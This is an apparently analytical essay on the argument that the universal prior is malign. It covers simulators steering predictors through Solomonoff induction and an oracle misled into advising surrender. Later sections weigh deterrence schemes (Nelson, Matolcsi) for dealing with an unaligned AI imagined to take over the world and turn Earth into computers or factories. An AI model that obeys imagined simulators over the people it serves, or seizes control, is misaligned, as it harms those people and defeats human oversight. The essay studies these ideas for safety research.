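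Dai compared the two hypotheses in a reply that Wyeth quotes. To keep the comparison simple, he assumed that both universes have the same laws and leave nothing to chance, but start differently. Write $K(x)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ for the length if the program gets $y$ for free. Let $L$ be the laws, $S$ the starting conditions, and $D$ the directions to the right place, which Dai calls a pointer. Leaving out what the pointer gets for free, the lengths are

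$$\text{Predictoria: }K(L)+K(S_P\mid L)+K(D_P\mid\ldots)$$

$$\text{Adversaria: }K(L)+K(S_A\mid L)+K(D_{sim}\mid\ldots)$$

Here $D_P$ points to the user's planet in Predictoria, and $D_{sim}$ points to a simulation of it in Adversaria. Neither formula has a term for Adversaria's computers or for its plan to influence anyone. The computers and the plan arise as Adversaria's universe runs forward from its starting conditions, just as the planet and the user do in Predictoria.

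Suppose the laws take 300 bits and the starting conditions 80 bits in both universes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the program | Predictoria | Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Starting conditions | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Pointer | 120 bits | 108 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 488 bits |

The program for Adversaria is 12 bits shorter, so it has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as much weight. If these are the only two hypotheses, the user should be about 99.98% confident that it is in the simulation.

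A small change in the lengths can reverse this. If Adversaria's starting conditions took 20 bits more than Predictoria's, the odds would be 256 to 1 against the simulation. Wyeth points out that a complete program must also specify when the simulators intervene. If that takes 12 bits, the two hypotheses are equally likely. Nobody knows any of these lengths to within even a thousand bits.

The pointer to the simulation could be shorter because of the anthropic update. Under the universal prior, the data might come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the program for Predictoria has to specify a planet, and then a sensor on it. Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers, so they ignore stars and dust without any extra instructions. Wyeth says that most of the pointer to the planet therefore adds no length to Adversaria's program.

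Wyeth traces the problem to a mistake in the universal prior. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer there. The true program therefore needs extra bits to specify a fact we already know. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument that the prior is malign, though he still guesses that it isn't malign in practice.

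Dai's argument also depends on the number of simulations. He imagines that Adversaria has colonised its universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. If each simulation has about the same weight as the original, together they have about a trillion times its weight. Dai acknowledges that some civilisations might never run such simulations, or might be unable to. If only one in a thousand did, the simulations would still have about a billion times the weight of the original.

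This works only if each simulation is about as easy to point to as the original planet. If the pointer has to specify the computer and then one of a trillion simulations by number, the number alone takes about 40 bits, since a trillion is about $2^{40}$. Each simulation then has about a trillionth of the weight it would have without the number, so all of them together count for no more than a single simulation that didn't need one.

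Dai says that if the simulations have more weight, people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from their usual physics. Different simulators would want different departures, and people in Predictoria would have a strong reason to work out which were most likely instead of assuming they cancel out.

Dai argues that the simulation hypothesis need not lose weight each time a decision passes and nothing strange happens, because the simulators can end a simulation some time after they intervene, then use the same computer to start another from a later point in the undisturbed history. There would always be new simulations that match everything the user has seen so far. Wyeth still expects the fear of intervention to fade eventually, although it could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

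### Copies made of real planets

In Dai's example, the "simulations" are full-scale physical reconstructions, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a similar plan. Humans lock someone in a room to think for a year, and ask a predictor what that person will write at the end. Aliens guess which data the humans have given the predictor. They build many predictors, give them the same data, and follow it with a message. If the humans' predictor produced that message, the aliens could take over the humans' system.

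Most predictors that have seen those data now belong to the aliens. If the humans' predictor reasons about which of these predictors it is likely to be, it will expect the aliens' message. This would happen even if it knew it was a physical machine, so correcting the mistake Wyeth found in the universal prior wouldn't be enough to protect it.

If the predictor were told to ignore simulations, the aliens could instead build "zoos", real planets that closely resemble the one where the humans evolved, and use nanobots there to influence what the person in the room writes. There would be no simulation to detect, and most planets with that history would be zoos.

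If the aliens running a zoo live in base reality, the planet they built is there too, so any diamonds the agent makes on it count in full, unlike diamonds in a simulation. But the agent might correctly conclude that its world isn't simulated and still be wrong about who controls what happens next.

### The oracle and the alien war

In a comment on Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the details of the universal prior aren't essential. She tells a story about a being that wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned it to save their world from creatures that are about to break in. The being soon learns enough to save the world, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. Its best explanation is that somebody is simulating the world from its point of view, so it works out what such simulators probably want and does that instead.

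Kosoy thinks any agent could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and can reason well enough about what other universes contain. The wizards' world has simple laws that need no simulator, but the simulation hypothesis has an advantage because it explains why the observations come from this particular being.

Matolcsi gives a version that doesn't need the universal prior. In his story, humans on the brink of war with aliens ask a superintelligent oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis. They ask for one probability if they go to war and another if they give in. The oracle always tries to answer honestly. By ordinary reasoning, the humans would almost certainly win, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust, so war should be more likely to earn the President's approval.

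A simulation containing little besides the oracle would not need much computing power, so there could be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably simulated and considers why anyone would run such a simulation. One good reason would be to influence real oracles, which can't tell that they are real and will reason in the same way.

Next, the oracle works out what the simulators are likely to want. Human values turn out to be unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values more common, so simulators are more likely to favour the aliens. Simulators who favour the aliens would show a simulated oracle a President who approves if the humans give in and disapproves if they go to war. So the oracle answers that giving in is more likely to earn approval.

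Suppose, using invented numbers, that the oracle is 99% confident that it is in one of these simulations. In base reality, the President has a 90% chance of approving after a war and a 20% chance after giving in. In the simulations, the President always disapproves of war and always approves of giving in. The oracle's probability of approval is then $0.01\times0.9=0.9\%$ for war and $0.01\times0.2+0.99=99.2\%$ for giving in. If the humans are real and take this advice, they give up a war they would probably have won, because the simulators ran some simulations elsewhere that take little compute.

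Matolcsi identifies two causes. One is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him, but it thinks he doesn't.

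Making the oracle assume that the humans exist would not solve the problem. Simulating everyone on Earth might still take few resources compared with those of a whole universe, and the simulators could influence that universe by controlling decisions made early in its history.

Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities when the humans needed expected values. A good decision in base reality could affect a large part of the universe, while a decision in a cheap simulation affects very little. Suppose it affects a million planets in base reality and the equivalent of one planet in the simulation. Weighting each chance of approval by the number of planets gives

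$$\text{war: }0.01\times0.9\times10^6=9{,}000$$

$$\text{give in: }0.01\times0.2\times10^6+0.99\times1\approx2{,}001$$

War is now the better choice, although the oracle's probabilities haven't changed. Leverage is also why Matolcsi turned down the $100 bet.

He regards the malign prior argument as a special case of this one. In his story, simulators matter because they live in a large universe and run many simulations. But if the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so we can't simply count them. The universal prior gives a way to weight them. The most influential simulators are then those whose universe takes few bits to describe, and they might need only one simulation if its location is easy to specify.

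### What a manipulated forecast would do to a diamond maximizer

Suppose a diamond maximizer relies on a separate predictor that uses the universal prior, and must choose between digging and running an unfamiliar program. It first asks the predictor how many units of diamond the maximizer's instruments will show in a century under each option. The program was written by the predictor's possible simulators, in the sense that running it would create copies of them and put the copies in charge of the planet. Xu suggests that beings in other universes would especially like to influence which program someone writes and runs next, because this could let them break into that person's universe.

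If the planet is real, digging yields 100 units and running the program yields none. In the simulation, the simulators make the instruments show 1 unit after digging and 200 after running the program. The forecasts use the odds of 4,096 to 1 from the earlier example.

| Action | Reading if the planet is real | Reading if it is simulated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 100 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Run the program | 0 | 200 | 199.95 |

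An agent that trusts the forecast runs the program. If its planet is real, it gets no diamonds and loses the planet. It could have discovered the mistake by checking the instruments after a century, but by then someone else would control them.

The agent has made the same mistake as the humans who consulted the oracle. It asked what its instruments would show, when it wanted to know how many diamonds there would be in base reality. If it counts only base-reality diamonds, digging has an expected score of $100/4097$, or about 0.024 units, and running the program has an expected score of zero. It should therefore dig, even though it is almost certain that its planet is simulated.

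An agent that counts simulated diamonds at full value could still decide to run the program, provided it thinks the simulators would make 200 units inside the simulation and not just change the reading. An agent that suspects it is on a zoo planet in base reality could also decide to run it, because the owners could add real diamonds to the planet or destroy the ones the agent makes.

Asking for expected values protects the diamond maximizer less than it protects Matolcsi's humans, because even a small simulation could let the agent gain diamonds outside it. With odds of 4,096 to 1, digging is worth so little to the agent that an expected gain of 0.025 units in the simulators' world would make it run the program. The simulators can therefore gain a lot of influence just by raising $p$, the agent's confidence that it is in a simulation, even if $q$, the chance that they would respond, stays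 small.

The argument also changes what AIXI-atomic should expect to find outside its simulated surroundings. In the earlier example, it believed in a giant computer made of classical atoms, which took 10,000 bits to describe, and it was unclear whether anyone had built it. Suppose life evolves in a simple atomic universe and builds the same computer. The program then only has to describe the universe and where to find the computer in it. If this takes 500 bits, AIXI-atomic should be almost certain that the computer has a builder, who might respond to a signal.

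A diamond maximizer could also be inside a program that someone else uses to make predictions. If a user in base reality applies the universal prior, its computer has to compute what happens in the agent's universe to get the program's output. That makes the user a simulator, although it may not know the agent exists. The agent can try to make the program's output match the user's data, then make a false prediction that leads the user to produce diamonds.

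For this plan, the agent needs a user who relies on the prior, and it needs to write somewhere that a short program would read. Nobody has to notice a signal or care about it. Christiano imagines a civilisation that spends a tiny fraction of its resources on such an attempt. It writes to many possible outputs for as long as it can, and never finds out whether any of them worked.

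## Does the argument that the universal prior is malign hold up?

Critics of Christiano's essay argue that a civilisation trying to influence its program's output may be wasting its effort, because it can't see that output. Suppose a program keeps its universe in one part of the computer's memory and writes its predictions to another part, which it never reads back. Nothing in the universe depends on what the program has written, so no experiment there could reveal it. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short one prints a 0 in the same case. The critics conclude that a program whose inhabitants could steer its output would need many extra instructions, and that such programs don't make up most of the prior.

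Christiano replies that the simulators don't need to know which program they are in. Many programs compute the same universe and read it in different ways, and the simulators only need some of them to print the right string. Suppose a user has recorded 01011 and the simulators want the user to expect a 1 next. They send 010111 as flashes of light, blue for 1 and red for 0. A program that reads the colours the other way round prints 101000. Its first bit doesn't match the record, so the user discards the program and its prediction of a 0 has no effect. If the simulators guess wrong about the colours, they waste one message and can send others.

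This seems to answer the worry about 0 and 1. The same ambiguity also halves the weight of the program that reads the user's camera, so it favours neither side. The remaining dispute is about how many bits each kind of program needs.

### Putting numbers on it

In an exchange with Christiano, one critic estimated the penalty for each step and gave a range. He thought there was a 50% chance that his estimate would fall within that range if he spent another hour on it.

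| What the program needs | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started before they are ready | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the data of important users | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the malign program** | **96 bits** | |
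| **A harmless program that makes the anthropic update itself** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

The harmless program picks out strings that matter to important decision-makers and weights them by the universal prior. It has no inhabitants who could plan a deception. On these figures it is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about $7\times10^{19}$ times as much weight. The critic later lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25, which reduces the gap to 51 bits.

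Christiano thinks the harmless program is harder to write than this. It has to define an important decision, while a civilisation can make itself conspicuous in whatever way is easiest to define, for example by controlling the most energetic events in its universe. He also notes that using 20 bits for the decisions to imitate and deceive implies that only about one civilisation in a million would make both, which he finds surprisingly low but doesn't rule out.

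He adds that an attempt could take few resources. If a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of 1%, it expects to use a hundredth of the resources, and its program loses less than 7 bits of weight. The critic answers that buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% also cuts your expected cost to $1, but you can then expect only a hundredth of a pair. Christiano replies that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the malign programs have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, the user gives them 99.9% of its confidence, and it still gives them 99.8% if their weight falls by half. This is correct, but it helps only simulators whose programs already far outweigh the true one, and the dispute is about whether they do.

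The estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. If every malign step takes the fewest bits in its estimated range and the harmless program takes the most, the malign program needs 53 fewer bits than the harmless one. That combination is unlikely because the estimates tend to rise and fall together, but a difference that could change by more than 100 bits can't support a firm conclusion. The critic has shown that malign programs need not dominate the prior, but hasn't ruled out that they do.

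### Predicting a predictor that you can't run

Another objection concerns computability rather than bit counts. No computer can compute the universal prior, and the simulators live inside a computation, so they can't run the prior or simulate anyone who runs it. If the user has a device that can run it, the user's world isn't computable, and the simulators can't search for it by simulation. They can affect the exact prior but can't work out what they want to do to it. If the user has an ordinary computer, it must be using an approximation, which the simulators can study. But a program that counts heavily in the exact prior may hardly count in the approximation, so the simulators may have no effect on it.

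Timing makes this worse. Suppose the simulators run a world in which someone's predictor runs many programs, one of which computes the simulators' own universe. That copy advances slowly, because the computer must also run all the other programs and simulate every irrelevant galaxy. By the time the simulators see the predictor read a message from the copy, the corresponding moment in their own history may be long past.

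The usual reply is that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it may take less computation than running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without building a second government with ten more experts. Chess programs can choose good moves even if they treat both players' moves beyond a certain depth as random. And if several people each know different facts about a pyramid, someone good at geometry can tell, without modelling how any of them thinks, which of them know enough to find its volume.

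These examples show that a rough model is often good enough. But unlike in the pyramid example, the simulators' model of the predictor contains a model of themselves, which contains a model of the predictor, and each layer is cruder than the one above it. A small error may then change the whole result. Similarly, the layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, but leaving it out makes the calculated drag badly wrong.

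In the worst case, the simulators see a forecast of their own message and write the opposite. The only forecast they can't falsify is then 50/50, which gives no information about the message. But if only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent with everyone's reasoning about everyone else, working this out gives 99 bits of information. Without a formal model of the simulators and the predictor, we can't say which case is closer to their situation.

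The malign prior argument works only if computable beings can predict how a user will apply an uncomputable prior, a premise that is usually left unstated. It is plausible that they can predict broad tendencies, such as which programming languages civilisations invent, but less plausible that they can predict the exact string one user has recorded.

### Is it a mistake to believe in the simulators?

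If simulations of a decision-maker outnumber the original, an agent that expects to be in one isn't making an error, and its simulators aren't exploiting a flaw. Wyeth used to hold this view. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he says he had trusted the universal prior as a guide to proper reasoning, so if it gave weight to simulators, people should too.

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, above all one with Sam Eisenstat. They persuaded him that Solomonoff induction, which doesn't assume that it is part of the world it predicts, would assign a low probability to its data coming from a sensor on a robot. It may therefore favor hypotheses in which someone was looking for robots, because they make such data more likely.

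In the earlier example, knowing that the data come from an important decision-maker was worth 60 bits. A predictor that assumed this from the start would give the 60 bits to every hypothesis, including the hypothesis that nobody is simulating anything. The universal prior in effect gives them only to hypotheses that, like the simulators' program, account for the choice of data. It could therefore exaggerate the odds in favour of simulators by a factor of up to $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$.

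Wyeth compares this with an argument for intelligent design. In that argument, you could easily have been a rock, so it is remarkable that you can think. Perhaps a thinking creator made the world and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you should find out what He wants before He overturns the natural order. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists." He once assumed that a preference for simple hypotheses would protect Solomonoff induction from such reasoning, but now thinks Solomonoff induction gives the argument more weight than we would.

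The objection therefore defeats only part of the case for believing in simulators. An agent may be right to believe in them because of the number of copies they run, as in Matolcsi's story about the oracle, but it is wrong to believe in them merely because it is surprised to be a machine. The universal prior gives the agent a single probability that combines both reasons, so the agent can't easily remove the bad one.

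Wyeth still doubts that simulators would get far. He lists what the argument demands of Adversaria, the simulators' universe:

1. Its laws must be simple.
2. Intelligent life must evolve there without being written into the program. If the program has to describe intelligence, it would be shorter to describe the user directly.
3. Life probably has to evolve quickly, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. The researcher Abram Demski noticed this problem.
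4. The inhabitants must care very much about influencing universes that they can't affect causally. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
5. They need a lot of computing power for their simulations.
6. They may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes, and it may be hard for any of them to reason about the rest.

He also requires the user's universe to be computable, and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, although they can do so only approximately.

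Some of these obstacles may be less serious than they seem. A program doesn't have to state a late time if it can wait for a signal, such as a short pattern in a particular place that would hardly ever occur there by chance. The simulators could then think for as long as they liked before sending it. The program that reads the user's camera also has to specify when to start, so Adversaria's program isn't the only one that needs this extra information. On coordination, Wyeth grants that simulators with different values might still push in the same direction, and Christiano expects them to make bargains early in their history.

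But each demand that only one simple universe in a thousand meets reduces the simulators' advantage by about 10 bits, so six independent demands would reduce it by 60 bits and cancel the whole advantage in the example. Wyeth also doubts that the simulators could have a large advantage, because the bits they save can't greatly exceed the bits needed to describe Adversaria's laws. Life spreads throughout Adversaria, so a short description of its laws is nearly a short description of intelligence too, and the true program could use that description to point to the user.

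### Does experience wear the belief away?

Simulators can influence what happens only by interfering, which is risky. Each important moment that passes normally is evidence against programs that predicted interference at that moment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the standard guarantee that the universal prior predicts accurately once it has seen enough data from a computable source.

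A theorem in Sterkenburg's chapter makes it possible to say how much error the guarantee allows. He measures a predictor's error by its log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gave a probability of 1/2, it loses 1 bit, and if it gave 1/1,024, it loses 10. For any data $x$ and any predictor $i$ in the mixture,

$$L_{\text{mixture}}(x)-L_i(x)\le-\log_2 w_i$$

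where $L$ is the total loss so far and $w_i$ is the weight that $i$ had at the start. Suppose that the true program is 500 bits long, as in the example of Predictoria, and always predicts correctly. The universal prior can then lose at most 500 bits in total, however long it runs. This limits how often a user can wrongly expect simulators to interfere.

| Probability the user gives to interference now | Loss if nothing happens | Most times this can occur |
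|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 12 bits | 41 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 500 |
| 1% | 0.0145 bits | about 34,000 |

As Dai points out, simulators can keep restarting simulations from the present moment, but this doesn't change the limit, because the theorem holds for every sequence of data. Restarting may keep most of the user's confidence in simulations of some kind, but it can't make the user expect interference at every important moment forever, because the user would exceed its 500 bits.

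Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. He suggests that pivotal moments are ones with short descriptions. There are only 1,023 descriptions of fewer than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 of the first million moments can have one, and such moments become rarer over time. A user should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation where somebody interferes at pivotal moments.

So Wyeth is right, contrary to Dai, that the expectation of interference would not be permanent. But a civilisation might make fewer than 41 decisions that shape its whole future, and it could make all of them while still almost certain that simulators were about to step in.

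The theorem also counts only errors in predicting data that the predictor receives. Suppose a predictor forecasts that digging for diamonds will lead to a disaster and that leaving the planet alone will not. The agent leaves the planet alone and no disaster occurs. The predictor loses no bits for its false forecast about digging, because that forecast is never tested. Wyeth points out in a comment that threats may therefore stay credible for longer than promises, since the simulators would carry out a threat only if the agent disobeyed.

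The agent tests a promise by obeying, but another commenter replies that the test may come after it has done something irreversible, such as building a copy of the simulators and handing over all its power.

### Predictors with limited time

No machine could compute the universal prior, so the problem may disappear in any predictor we could build. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a version of Solomonoff induction limited to programs up to some length that finish within some number of steps. This version keeps a form of the error bound. Its total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any efficient predictor within the limits by at most the number of bits needed to describe that predictor.

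A second commenter objects that a time limit would usually rule out our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The limit would also exclude Adversaria, but the remaining programs would be whatever a brute-force search happened to find, rather than descriptions of possible worlds, and one of them might be a learning program with its own goals.

The first commenter accepts shortcuts because most science outside particle physics consists of them. He also doubts that a learning program would win, since a program that runs another program is almost never the shortest way to write the second one. The second commenter replies that a learning program can be much shorter than a description of a complicated world.

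Both points are sound, and one calculation can combine them. Suppose a direct description of the world takes 10,000 bits and a learning program takes 1,000. The learning program makes errors while it discovers the world from the data. If correcting those errors takes fewer than 9,000 bits, the learning program ends up with more weight than the direct description. Whether it does depends on how well it learns, which the cut-off alone doesn't determine.

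The two then argue about whether the error bound rules out a learner with goals. The second commenter says he would pay perhaps $400 for a post that explained why it did. He seems right that the bound limits only the sum of all errors, so a program can predict perfectly for any length of time and then make one false prediction when it matters. If that prediction gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand, it uses up only about 10 bits of the bound. The bound applies equally to harmless and malign programs and doesn't restrict when errors occur.

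A predictor could instead penalise slow programs without excluding them. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, a program that takes $10^{30}$ times as many steps as another is penalised by about 100 bits more. This reduces the influence of simulators who live in a large universe and run other universes inside it. It also reduces the weight of the true program, because the user's universe is slow to compute too, so quick approximations would outweigh both.

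But an approximation can be influenced by Adversaria without running it. Matolcsi's oracle worked out by general reasoning that its simulators probably existed and what they would want, without ever simulating them. A sufficiently capable predictor could likewise reason about simulators even if a time limit stops it from computing them in detail.

Setting a time limit also gives up the property that made the prior universal. Sterkenburg points out that someone who approximates the prior must eventually stop and issue a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor can no longer be universally reliable, and if no computable rule decides it, nobody can carry out the procedure.

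The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor gives the higher probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. For example, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances never learns that a string of zeros will continue.

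Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that two defences of the universal prior conflict. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, but defenders reply that any two versions almost surely converge as data come in. It is also uncomputable, but they reply that we can approximate it. However, each computable approximation gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may do this to different sequences. They are then not guaranteed to converge, and the same evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement.

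This limits what we can infer about real predictors from the universal prior. Two approximations might disagree forever about whether simulators will interfere, however much evidence they share. Proving that the ideal prior is malign or safe would not prove the same of a given approximation, so we would have to study each approximation separately.

### Refusing to respond

Simulators who want influence have no reason to simulate an agent that ignores them. Some commenters on Wyeth's post therefore see the malign prior as a problem about decisions more than beliefs. One of them puts it as a comparison of two probabilities. Let $q$ here stand for the real world and $q_M$ for a world where simulators $M$ produce the agent's observations in order to influence it. The prior is malign for this agent if, given its observations $O$,

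$$P(q\mid O)<P(q_M\mid O)$$

But $M$ runs the simulation only if it expects the agent to respond. If the agent ignores $M$ when it decides what to do, $M$ doesn't run the simulation, and $P(q_M\mid O)$ is zero. By refusing to respond, the agent ensures that nobody simulates it for this purpose.

The reply is that an agent needs beliefs before it can decide anything. It needs a model of the simulators to work out that refusing would remove their motive, and that model comes from the prior. Nothing marks a malign hypothesis as malign, so the agent may just find that its world-model predicts a terrible result for every action except one. It can't disregard its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, because that would be another belief derived from the same prior.

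The reply is convincing when a separate predictor supplies the forecasts, as in the example of the diamond maximizer choosing between digging and running an unfamiliar program. The maximizer sees only numbers, and the predictor isn't choosing anything, so neither can refuse. The reply is less convincing when a single agent does all the reasoning and can see why it expects a disaster. That agent could notice that its expectation depends entirely on beings who are simulating it to change its mind. It would then need a policy of refusal that the simulators could predict, and the commenter who proposes this concedes that nobody has yet formalised the decision theory it requires.

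An agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions is also vulnerable to this. It doesn't try to influence beings in other universes, but it can still believe it is in one of their simulations. If it thinks 99.9% of its copies are in simulations where obedience brings a huge reward, it will obey, because obedience causes the reward there.

Competition might also remove the simulators' motive. If a great many of them try to influence the same users in different directions, each may gain too little to justify the effort. But if most give up, the few who continue gain a great deal, so Christiano expects the number of simulators to settle at a level where they still hold most of the weight.

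Simulators might instead all refrain from manipulation, because those who use the universal prior to learn about their own world could be manipulated themselves. If they reason alike, each should expect that deciding to manipulate others makes it more likely to be manipulated, and all of them would be better off if nobody did it. But simulators who have stopped relying on the prior don't have this reason to hold back, since they can manipulate those who still use it without fearing the same treatment.

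Even an agent that could ignore everyone who tries to influence it through a simulation might not want to. Ignoring them would keep a diamond maximizer from being tricked into giving up a real planet, but it would also turn away any simulators who would have kept their word and made diamonds in base reality.

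## Could simulators buy, threaten or redirect an agent whose goal lies outside?

Even simulators who keep their word have to offer something that the agent values. If only carbon in base reality counts toward a diamond maximizer's goal, simulators who live there can offer it planets in their own world. An agent that values only the world it can see has no use for those planets. Its simulators could instead offer it more carbon inside the simulation, or threaten to switch off the computer, but neither would matter to the agent that wants diamonds in base reality.

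### Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed that people could use a promise about simulations to protect themselves from a hostile AI. In his example, the AI wants to calculate a number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. People would announce in advance that, if they build a friendly AI instead, they will have it run a copy of the hostile one, with the same goal, beliefs and inputs, up to the point where the copy decides whether to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it spares humanity, they will let it finish in some harmless way. A hostile AI that has read the announcement can't be sure that it isn't the copy.

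Nelson gave the plan a low but non-negligible chance of working. He also suggested a second promise, in case people designed the first one badly. People would promise to ask the friendly AI later which promise would have been most effective, and then to act as if they had made that one.

He quantified the idea in *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), which considers a version of AIXI with limited computing time. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody else knows which of them is competent, so they toss a coin to decide who builds it. Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build a copy of AIXI and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. Her AI will cut off the copy's rewards unless the copy leaves people a reasonable amount of freedom.

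Nelson sets AIXI's expected reward at 1 if it takes over the world without regard for anyone, and at 0.999 if it takes over but lets people live as they like. Defying Alice earns AIXI nothing if it is her copy, so it should comply if it thinks the chance that it is her copy is greater than 0.001. Since $2^{-10}$ is about 0.001, AIXI should comply even if the program for the hypothesis that Alice won is up to about 10 bits longer than the program for the hypothesis that Bob won. The two hypotheses describe the same world up to the coin toss. After that, they differ mainly in how they locate AIXI, which they might describe as "the first powerful AI ever built" if Bob won and "the second" if Alice did.

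Both of Nelson's AIs can be rewarded inside a simulation, because a calculation can be finished on a simulated computer and AIXI's reward is one of its inputs. But a diamond maximizer that counts only diamonds in base reality gains nothing from such rewards. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists a goal that refers to entities "outside any simulation" among the things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof". However, such a goal makes an agent immune only to rewards and punishments inside the simulation. Simulators with planets to spare can still offer it diamonds in base reality.

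### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi describes such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose humans eventually build an AI that shares their values and take control of a large part of the universe. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build a superintelligent AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is barely able to take over its world. If a simulated AI takes over and spares the people there, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.

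To earn the planets, the AI has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and change its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it can find out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or starts by testing the simulation hypothesis, the simulators stop it, and it gets at most a server to run on.

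The plan depends on the rule against testing. If a diamond maximizer had a perfect test for whether it was in a simulation and could run it without penalty, it would spare the Earth in simulations and mine it in base reality, and the real humans would gain nothing. Under Matolcsi's rule, an AI that runs the test in a simulation forfeits ten planets. An AI that obeys can investigate later and may become confident that its world is real, but by then it has already changed its code.

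Let $p$ be the agent's credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that the only alternative is base reality. By sparing the Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. It should accept the offer when

$$10p>1-p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{11}$$

Now suppose that $p$ is its credence in simulations of any kind, and that only a fraction $r$ of them have simulators who would pay. In the others, sparing the Earth costs the agent nothing, because the planet wasn't real anyway. The condition becomes

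$$10\,r\,p>1-p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{1}{1+10r}$$

| Fraction of simulations that pay | Credence in a simulation needed to accept |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 16.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% |

An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation should accept an offer of ten planets for one if the simulators would deliver the ten planets in more than about one simulation in 10,000. The agent in the earlier digging example was equally sure but put the chance of a response at only one in a million, so it should refuse. It would accept only if learning about the offer made delivery seem at least a hundred times more likely.

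The ten planets also have to be in base reality. *Message to Any Future AI*, which develops Nelson's idea, would tell an AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence, and that the test has an unknown number of levels. The diamond maximizer should therefore count only those in base reality who would give it the planets when it estimates $r$.

An AI that spares the Earth may lose more than one planet. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into factories, and a slower start puts some galaxies out of reach forever. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. If expanding alien civilisations are also claiming territory, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose up to one part in a hundred million. Either loss is much larger than ten planets. He proposes that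 the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more. If the loss is $c$ and the reward is $G$, the agent needs a credence above $c/(c+rG)$, and this threshold stays the same if the loss and the reward grow in proportion.

The simulators could make their offer look better by putting some of the simulated AIs in a small universe. A real AI would then have to consider that the world outside might be so much larger than its own that a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything it could see. Matolcsi also suggests tampering with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates how often humans succeed, though he is unsure whether this is ethical. A real AI then couldn't fully trust its own low estimate. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes simulations in which the simulators delete the evidence of an outside world from mathematics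 and logic themselves.

### Would anyone pay?

Matolcsi wrote his post as a reply to Soares, whose essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues against the hope that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Soares accepts that there may be simulated copies of an AI, but he sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to give the AI resources in the outer world for being nice to humans.

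Matolcsi answers that an AI would ask who might want to simulate this moment in history. Descendants of the people who lived through it are an obvious possibility, and they have at least as much reason to be interested as anyone. The AI could also read his post and learn that some humans do want to pay.

The post is only weak evidence of payment, since it takes little effort to write. In the comments, one reader objects that nothing people do today can bind them after they have succeeded. He compares Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks a child who solemnly promised one part in a hundred million of that fortune would usually keep the promise. According to another comment, the AI won't know whether people will keep their word and will put the chance at one half. If people like Matolcsi ran every simulation in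 question, a one-half chance would raise the required credence only from 9.1% to 16.7%.

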